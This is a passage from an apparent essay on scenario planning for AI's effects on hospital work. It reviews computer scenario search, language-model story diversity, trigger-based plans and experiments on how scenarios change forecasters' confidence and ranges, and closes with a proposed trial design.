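The individual stories are less convincing than the endings. In the scenario that ends with Russia attacking Ukraine, Ukraine first appeals to Iran for support and threatens Russia. The program can return any chain of events that satisfies the rules, so an analyst who took warning signs from this story would have watched for the wrong events. The measure of diversity is also crude, because it counts two endings as fully different even when one only adds a war to the other. Six of the eight endings include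 a war involving Iran.

In a second study, of shipping routes, the program found that container lines might divert from the Suez Canal, as they did from December 2023. It missed the resulting stoppages at European factories in January 2024, even when allowed seven events instead of five. For the Panama Canal, it could not produce the shipping company Maersk's decision to move some cargo by rail, because the researchers had not put a railway in the model. A machine search therefore still depends on people to imagine the possible events, though not the finished scenarios.

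The program has two advantages over a workshop. It doesn't rank futures by likelihood, so it gives familiar stories no preference, and an analyst can rerun it whenever conditions change. The search through possible wars took about eight seconds on a laptop. The program was used on wars and shipping, so its value for AI is untested. To use it, the hospital planner would have to write rules for how courts, insurers and suppliers act, and the hardest rules to write would cover things those groups have never done.

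### Do language models repeat the familiar stories?

Language models could write scenarios without such a detailed set of rules. Abdelwahed and colleagues object that the models' stories read smoothly but often become inconsistent. For a planner who wants variety, a more serious worry is that the stories may be too similar. A language model learns from existing text, which contains many stories like *Terminator* and few about hospitals that don't adopt useful billing software. In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, people who received ideas from a language model wrote stories that readers rated more highly but that were also more alike.

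Asking a model for more drafts is a slow way to find neglected futures. If each independent draft has a 0.5% chance of containing a particular neglected future, the chance that it appears at least once is 39% in 100 drafts and 92% in 500. Someone would then have to notice it among hundreds of familiar stories. Using several models may not help much either, since companies train them on much of the same text. Sarma and colleagues used models from three companies to draft their review. They saw no sign that the models' errors pushed the analysis in one direction, but stayed alert to blind spots the models might share. Their finding is only mildly reassuring, because human reviewers can have the same blind spots.

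The planner can reduce the problem by choosing each future before asking a model to write about it. She could pick Idle Software from her table, ask for ten ways it might come about, and then do the same for the other combinations she has selected. The model can't turn Idle Software into a takeover story without breaking her instructions, though it may repeat the same few causes. She should judge the results by the number of distinct causes and endings, because 100 polished drafts with three endings cover few possibilities.

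### Signs that should change the plan

However the planner finds her scenarios, she needs to know when to act on them. Sarma and colleagues argue that officials underuse forecasts because a probability rarely shows what difference a decision would make. An official who learns that an event has a 20% chance still doesn't know whether a new policy would make it 10% or 30%. Scenarios, on the other hand, often describe consequences but not how likely they are. Sarma and colleagues want planners to combine forecasts and scenarios by asking conditional questions. For example, the planner could ask how much work hospitals will hand over by 2032 if suppliers accept liability for errors, and how much if they refuse. Sarma and colleagues report that, in their experience, organisations rarely combine forecasts and planning unless senior officials direct them to.

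They also find that AI forecasting relies on a narrow range of methods, and they want more historians, econometricians and cognitive scientists to take part. Their own review has a similar gap, because they largely assume that investment and progress will continue. They accept that a long stagnation is plausible but don't develop that scenario in detail.

Their main practical proposal is to tie plans to triggers, observable events that would make planners reconsider. For example, plans that assume slow progress would need a new look if AI completed several-week software projects without human help, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Different decisions need different triggers, so safety rules should respond to what AI can do, while employment policy can respond to changes in jobs and productivity.

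The second trigger would be hard to use, because AI companies hold most of the relevant data and have reasons to emphasise how much their systems contribute. Public tests are also imperfect signals, since top models often reach near-perfect scores within two years. A trigger is useful only if it leaves enough time to respond. Sarma and colleagues accept that if AI advances as fast as some forecasters expect, people may have to make the most important decisions before the evidence is clear.

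For the hospitals, the most useful trigger would identify Paper Flood, the only scenario on the grid that needs the 1,500 clerks whom the college can train at short notice. Training each one costs 20,000, a surplus clerk costs another 40,000, and a missing clerk costs 60,000. If *p* is the probability of Paper Flood, training is worthwhile when

20,000 + 40,000 × (1 − *p*) < 60,000 × *p*

which means when *p* is above 60%.

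Suppose the planner initially gives each of her four scenarios a 25% probability. She first considers using a sharp rise in disputed bills as her trigger. She thinks a rise is 90% likely in Paper Flood and in Machine Against Machine, which begin the same way, and 10% likely in the other two, so seeing one would increase the probability of Paper Flood only to 45%. A court ruling that hospitals must pay for their software's errors would better distinguish Paper Flood from Machine Against Machine. If such a ruling is 80% likely in Paper Flood and 20% likely in each of the others, seeing both signs would raise the probability of Paper Flood to about 77%. She should therefore prepare the college when disputes rise, and start the training if the ruling follows.

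These triggers cover only the futures she has listed, so she also needs one that doesn't belong to any scenario. Each year she could forecast a few important figures with 80% intervals. If her intervals were well calibrated and the errors independent, any two given figures would both fall outside them only 4% of the time. Two large misses in the same year would be a good reason to bring the group back together and reopen the list, though they wouldn't show which future had arrived.

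## Experiments on whether scenarios widen judgement

A workshop like the planner's takes senior staff away from their jobs for days and may not change much about what they expect. Companies adopted scenario planning long before anyone tested whether it changes expectations. By 1981, 38% of the Fortune 1000, the largest American companies, reported using it. When Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) reviewed the research for *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, they found only three experiments on managers' judgement, all of which used students. They also found a field study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but that may be because successful companies have more time and money for scenarios.

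### Wider ranges and higher confidence

Two of the three student experiments seem to contradict each other. In Schoemaker's *Multiple scenario development* (1993), MBA students chose their own strategic issues and forecast related figures, such as a profit margin or a market share. They gave a range around each forecast and widened the ranges after using scenarios.

Schoemaker suggests that scenarios work by using one bias to offset another. People find detailed stories too believable, as the Linda problem showed, and they also make forecasts with ranges that are too narrow. A vivid account of a company losing half its customers may make that loss seem more likely than it is, but it also reminds the forecaster that the loss could happen, which widens the range.

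In Kuhn and Sniezek's *Confidence and Uncertainty in Judgmental Forecasting* (1996), 186 psychology undergraduates read zero, one or two scenarios about a quantity such as the murder rate in Chicago or the world's population, then forecast that quantity over the next 50 years. Those who read any scenario were more confident in their forecasts than those who read none, and reading two conflicting scenarios did not lower confidence compared with reading one.

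Phadnis and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. Schoemaker had no control group, so his students might have widened their ranges just because they were answering a second time or had guessed the purpose of the exercise. His students also knew the subjects they were asked about. Few psychology students have thought about Chicago's murder rate in 50 years' time, so even a short story about it could make them feel they knew something about it.

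The two experiments also measured different things. A confidence rating shows how much people trust their own forecast, while a range shows how far off they think it could be. After reading two scenarios, the hospital planner might feel she understood the subject better and raise her confidence from 5 to 7 out of 10, but also widen her 80% interval from 15–50% to 10–60%. Kuhn and Sniezek measured both, and the number and type of scenarios affected how uncertain their students were about the values. So the experiments conflict less than they first appear to, and anyone testing scenarios should ask for both a rating and a range.

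Most other evidence also indicates that scenarios make people more confident. *When providing optimistic and pessimistic scenarios can be detrimental* (Goodwin, Gönül and Önkal, 2019) describes a 1987 experiment in which Schnaars and Topol gave people optimistic, pessimistic and middle scenarios for sales. The participants became more confident in their forecasts but no more accurate. In 2013 Önkal and colleagues found greater confidence even when people gave their forecasts as intervals, which is harder to reconcile with Schoemaker's result.

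In the two experiments in *Contrast effects in judgmental forecasting*, people made a forecast based on one scenario, and some had also seen an opposing one. Those who had seen both made more extreme forecasts in the direction of the scenario they were using, and were more confident in them. Logically, the opposing scenario should make no difference, because it describes another possible world. A planner who has just read Quiet Offices may think Paper Flood needs more clerks than she otherwise would, and her estimates for the corners of the grid would then be too far apart.

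### Experts who changed their recommendations

Phadnis and colleagues tested scenarios on people who advise on real investments. They ran three one-day workshops for American transport agencies, which had invited shipping executives, government planners and others who knew the region. A few days beforehand, each expert filled in a questionnaire on whether the agency should make each proposed investment over the next 30 years, and how sure they were. The researchers then assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios. In the morning, experts with the same scenario met to discuss it and judge which investments would be useful in it. After lunch, the groups compared their results. The experts answered the questionnaire again at the end of the morning and of the afternoon.

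| | State transport department | Ocean port |
|---|---|---|
| Investments considered | 16 | 15 |
| Judgements compared, before and after the full day | 343 | 285 |
| Judgements that changed | 189 (55%) | 198 (69%) |
| Confidence | No significant change | 0.811 before, 0.814 after |

A judgement counted as changed if the expert switched between yes and no or became more or less sure. At the port, experts were on average about 81% confident that their own recommendation was right, both before and after the workshop. Many individual answers changed, but the increases and decreases in confidence almost exactly cancelled out.

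The changes after the morning session had a clearer pattern. At the port, 47% of all changed judgements became more favourable to the investment. The share was 63% when the expert's group had found the investment useful in its scenario, and 31% when the group had found it wasteful. After a morning working on one scenario, experts tended to move towards what suited that scenario. If the planner's colleagues spend most of their workshop on Quiet Offices, they may likewise leave with a plan suited to that scenario.

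Random assignment makes this comparison stronger evidence than a count of changes. But the experts who changed their recommendations had also voted on which investments were useful. An expert who came to like a rail line during the discussion could vote for it and then recommend it, whatever the scenario contained.

Experts who began with the highest confidence were less likely to change their minds. About 36% of their judgements changed after the morning session, compared with 56% of all judgements at the transport department and 71% at the port. This is partly because experts who start at the top of the confidence scale can't become more confident when a scenario supports them.

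The third workshop asked 27 experts at a federal agency how to invest in 13 types of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. They could choose among four strategies, ranging from committing to specific projects (the least flexible) to setting money aside (the most flexible). Support for the least flexible strategy fell from 65% to 50% over the day. Support for the second most flexible rose from 12% to 23%, and for the most flexible from 7% to 11%. The planner's staged plan offers the same kind of flexibility as these two. Half the answers still favoured immediate commitment, perhaps because the experts thought American roads and railways needed urgent repair in any future.

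None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies wanted every expert's advice for their own planning. Some answers would have changed anyway, since people often answer differently a few days later. A day's discussion with well-informed colleagues might also have made people favour flexibility, even without scenarios. The port's questionnaire had seven levels of confidence, compared with four at the transport department, so it could record smaller changes. The statistical tests for the third workshop treated its 351 pairs of answers as independent, although they came from only 27 people, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

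The remaining student experiment, by Meissner and Wulf in 2013, was about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, the planner might buy software described as coding 95% of bills correctly but reject the same software if told it gets 5% wrong. According to Phadnis and colleagues, using scenarios reduced this bias, and the students rated their decisions as better. Reducing framing bias would be a benefit even if nobody's forecast became wider. The students' ratings are weaker evidence, because people can find scenarios helpful even when the scenarios do harm.

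### When two scenarios made forecasts worse

Goodwin and colleagues found this with 68 business students taking a forecasting course in Turkey. The students saw 20 weeks of demand for each of six phones and tablets, forecast the next week's demand, and decided how many of each to make. One group saw only the graphs. The other two also read an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario for each product, written in mild language for one group and strong language for the other. One pair of scenarios described a phone that was getting good reviews but whose maker was in a dispute with the supplier of a vital part.

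The researchers had generated the demand figures at random around an average of 125 units, so the best forecast was always 125.

| Group | Average error in units | Expected sales from the students' production plans |
|---|---|---|
| Graphs only | 16.9 | 665 |
| Graphs and mild scenarios | 24.3 | 628 |
| Graphs and strong scenarios | 23.4 | 643 |

A standard forecasting program had an average error of 10.7. Students with scenarios did worst, yet they rated the scenarios above 4 out of 5 for usefulness in forecasting.

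All the groups paid too much attention to the latest week. For the products with steadier demand, students who saw only graphs raised their forecasts by about 11 units for every 10 units that week's demand was above the product's average. Students who also read scenarios raised theirs by about 15. Goodwin and colleagues infer that these students believed whichever scenario matched the latest movement and discounted the other. They didn't ask the students which scenario they believed, but the pattern is hard to explain if the students weighed both equally.

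The scenarios also did not make students less overconfident. The students estimated the probability that demand would be within 5% of their forecast. For a forecast of 125, the correct probability was about 38% for the steadier products and 20% for the more variable ones. The students' answers implied too little variation in demand in 402 of 408 cases, and the groups did not differ significantly.

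This was a hard test for scenarios, because the demand was random and nothing in the stories could help predict it. In a real company, a dispute with a supplier would be worth knowing about. The students also read scenarios that someone else had written, and some earlier research suggests people become less overconfident when they write their own. But the experiment shows that presenting both sides doesn't ensure people consider both. A planner who reads about a software takeover and a collapse of the AI boom on the day an impressive new model appears may remember mainly the takeover.

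### Asking for surprising values

If people ignore one of two scenarios, a group might do better to ask directly for a wider range of values. In Stage 4 of the standard procedure, groups look for extreme but plausible outcomes, and Derbyshire and colleagues tested whether "plausible" is the right word to use. They recruited 264 native English speakers with degrees online and paid each £3 for a task of about 20 minutes. Participants studied diagrams of the forces behind British house prices and Covid-19 deaths in England, saw the figures for August 2021, and then gave a high and a low value for 2022. The researchers chose at random whether to ask for "surprising", "plausible" or "probable" values.

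The gap between the high and low house prices averaged about £193,000 for "surprising", £91,000 for "plausible" and £76,000 for "probable". The next table gives the differences as effect sizes (Cohen's *d*), which divide the difference between two averages by the typical spread of individual answers.

| Comparison of ranges | Covid-19 deaths | House prices |
|---|---|---|
| "Surprising" wider than "probable" | 0.33 | 0.85 |
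| "Surprising" wider than "plausible" | 0.29 | 0.66 |
| "Plausible" wider than "probable" | 0.19 (not significant) | 0.27 |

"Plausible" therefore widened the range a little for house prices, but not reliably for deaths. The high values did not differ significantly between "plausible" and "probable" on either subject. The results for deaths are less secure than those for house prices, because a few people gave enormous numbers and the tests checked for a difference in only one direction. With an ordinary two-sided test, the difference between the "surprising" and "plausible" values for deaths would narrowly miss the usual threshold for significance. The complexity of the diagrams made no detectable difference.

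People who are asked for a surprising number may supply one without changing their minds about what will happen. That would be a problem if the aim were to change beliefs, but it matters less for stage 4, where the group only needs extreme values to build scenarios from. If the planner asked her colleagues for a surprising workload, someone might mention the tripled workload that they had dismissed as implausible.

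Derbyshire and colleagues measured how wide the ranges were, but not how often they contained the outcome. Whether wider ranges are better depends on how narrow they were to begin with. The "surprising" house-price ranges were about 2.1 times as wide as the "plausible" ones. Suppose a forecaster's errors follow a bell curve and her 80% intervals contain the outcome only half the time. Making them 2.1 times as wide would raise that to about 85%, much closer to the 80% she claimed. But if her intervals already contained the outcome 80% of the time, the same change would raise that to more than 99%. Her intervals would then be far too wide, and she might pay for training places that the hospitals would almost never use.

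### When every future seems more likely

The probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes can't add up to more than 100%, whereas ranges have no such limit. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found that scenario exercises could push experts' totals past 100%. For his book *Expert Political Judgment*, he had political experts imagine many ways Canada might break up and the Japanese economy might develop. Econlib (2006) reports that the experts' probabilities added up to about 100% before the exercise, and that the average expert's probabilities for the Canadian possibilities added up to 158% afterwards.

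The experts' probabilities added up to 158%, which is a mistake whatever happened in Canada. Support theory predicts this kind of error, because the exercise divided broad possibilities into named parts. The exercise also raised the experts' probabilities for events that did not happen, but that alone is weak evidence of a mistake, because an event with a true chance of 20% usually doesn't happen.

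Tetlock divided experts into hedgehogs, who explain events with one big theory, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and are readier to change their minds. Foxes generally forecast better. But the scenario exercises misled foxes who specialised in the subject the most, while hedgehogs avoided much of the error because they dismissed the stranger possibilities. The planner would probably want open-minded specialists at her workshop, but on this evidence their probabilities most need checking afterwards. Inviting hedgehogs instead would be a poor remedy because, as CXO Advisory notes in a summary of Tetlock's book, closed-minded experts make bold predictions whose benefits don't make up for their inaccuracy.

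The simplest correction is to divide each probability by the total. In the following invented example, the planner considers three levels of software use in 2032, and her workshop raises the total to 158%. The number beside each probability is the Brier score she would get if that outcome happened. This version of the score adds up the squared errors for all three outcomes, and a lower score is better.

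| Software use | Before the workshop | After the workshop | After dividing by 1.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 50% / 0.40 | 70% / 0.50 | 44% / 0.48 |
| Low | 35% / 0.70 | 55% / 0.80 | 35% / 0.66 |
| High | 15% / 1.10 | 33% / 1.24 | 21% / 0.94 |

Her uncorrected probabilities after the workshop score worst in every row. They add up to 1.58, but only one of the outcomes can happen, so across many such lists, outcomes would occur only 63% as often as she said (1 / 1.58). Dividing each probability by the total removes this average error and keeps the extra weight she gave to high use after the workshop. The corrected forecast scores better than her original one if use turns out low or high, and worse if use is in the middle, so the workshop has helped her only if she had been too sure of the middle.

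Dividing each probability by the total doesn't correct the extra probability that one outcome receives because its story was more detailed than the others. It can also make a good forecast slightly worse, for example by reducing the probability of an outcome that then happens from 90% to 82%. And if the list doesn't include "something else" before the division, all the probability will go to futures that somebody has named.

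A much larger experiment suggests that scenario training can improve accuracy if it also warns people against giving mutually exclusive outcomes probabilities that add up to more than 100%. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, randomly assigned 1,593 forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. Both courses took about 45 minutes. Scenario training taught people to generate new futures and consider more possibilities, but also warned them about totals above 100% and about predicting too much change. Probability training taught them to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

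The forecasters then answered questions about world events from September 2011 to April 2012. The table averages the scores of people who worked alone, people who could see others' forecasts, and teams. It covers only questions that were open for at least a month. On a yes-or-no question, someone who always answered 50% would score 0.50.

| Training | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
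|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| Scenario | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| Probability | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.24 |

Over the whole year, forecasters with scenario training were significantly more accurate than those with none, and those with probability training were more accurate still. Nearly all the benefit of scenario training came in the first week, perhaps because considering more possibilities helps most when there is little news to go on. If so, scenario training might also help with forecasts of the distant future, but the questions were open for an average of 102 days, far less than the six years in the planner's forecast. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of imagining more futures from the benefit of the warnings. For the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training.

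### A trial with AI scenarios

These experiments dealt with subjects such as transport, phone sales, house prices and foreign politics. AI could be different, because many people have a vivid disaster in mind before they read any scenarios. Reading a set of scenarios might make that disaster seem less dominant, or people might notice only the scenario that matches it, as in the Turkish experiment.

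A trial could recruit people who have to plan for AI, such as hospital managers, and assign them at random to four groups. The first would read the facts that the scenarios rely on, without the stories. The second would read one scenario, and the third would read four from a published set. The fourth would read the same four, add a surprising value for each important figure, and correct any probabilities that didn't total 100%. If the first group's judgements changed as much as the third's, the facts would explain the change and the stories would be unnecessary. A fifth group could receive forecasts instead. Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) made a similar comparison between scenarios and forecasts in *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis*, for people choosing how to manage a fishery.

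Everyone would list the futures they considered possible, divide 100 points among them and "something else", give 80% intervals for several figures, and separately rate their confidence. Half of each group would answer before and after reading, and the other half only afterwards, in case the first questionnaire itself broadened people's thinking. Everyone would answer again three months later, since Phadnis and colleagues point out that nobody knows how long the effect of scenarios lasts. They would also choose between training plans like the planner's, because a wider view has little practical value if it leads to the same decision.

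Some of the figures should have known outcomes within a year, such as the share of healthcare businesses that use AI. The organisers could then score each interval in a way that rewards accuracy without rewarding width for its own sake. A standard score for an 80% interval is

score = width + 10 × (distance by which the outcome falls outside)

and lower is better. The planner's interval for software's share of the hours, 15% to 50%, has a width of 35, and her deputy's, 27% to 33%, has a width of 6. If the outcome is 30%, the planner scores 35 and the deputy scores 6. If it is 40%, the planner still scores 35, but the deputy scores 6 + 10 × 7 = 76. A group that widened its intervals without needing to would get a worse average score than the group that read only facts.

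To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size *d* between two groups, the trial would need about 15.7 / *d*² people in each group. An effect of 0.3, close to what Derbyshire and colleagues found for Covid-19 deaths, requires about 174 people per group, or roughly 700 for four groups. Workshops require more people because team members influence one another, which makes their answers more alike. If the correlation within teams of six is 0.1, the total rises by half, to more than 1,000. Derbyshire and colleagues also think that testing a full scenario exercise would take several hundred knowledgeable people, working in matched teams for several days. Starting with the reading trial makes sense because it is much cheaper. The workshops would be worth running only if reading has some effect or if there is good reason to think that writing scenarios works differently.

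A longer list of futures would not necessarily be a success. People who read four scenarios might list more futures than before but give fewer points to "something else", because the set feels complete. Students and mechanics made the same error when they judged why a car wouldn't start. The organisers should therefore choose a main measure in advance, or they could claim success if any measure improved. Because the scored questions would cover only a year, the trial could show whether scenarios had damaged people's short-range calibration, but not whether their wider views of the 2030s were right.
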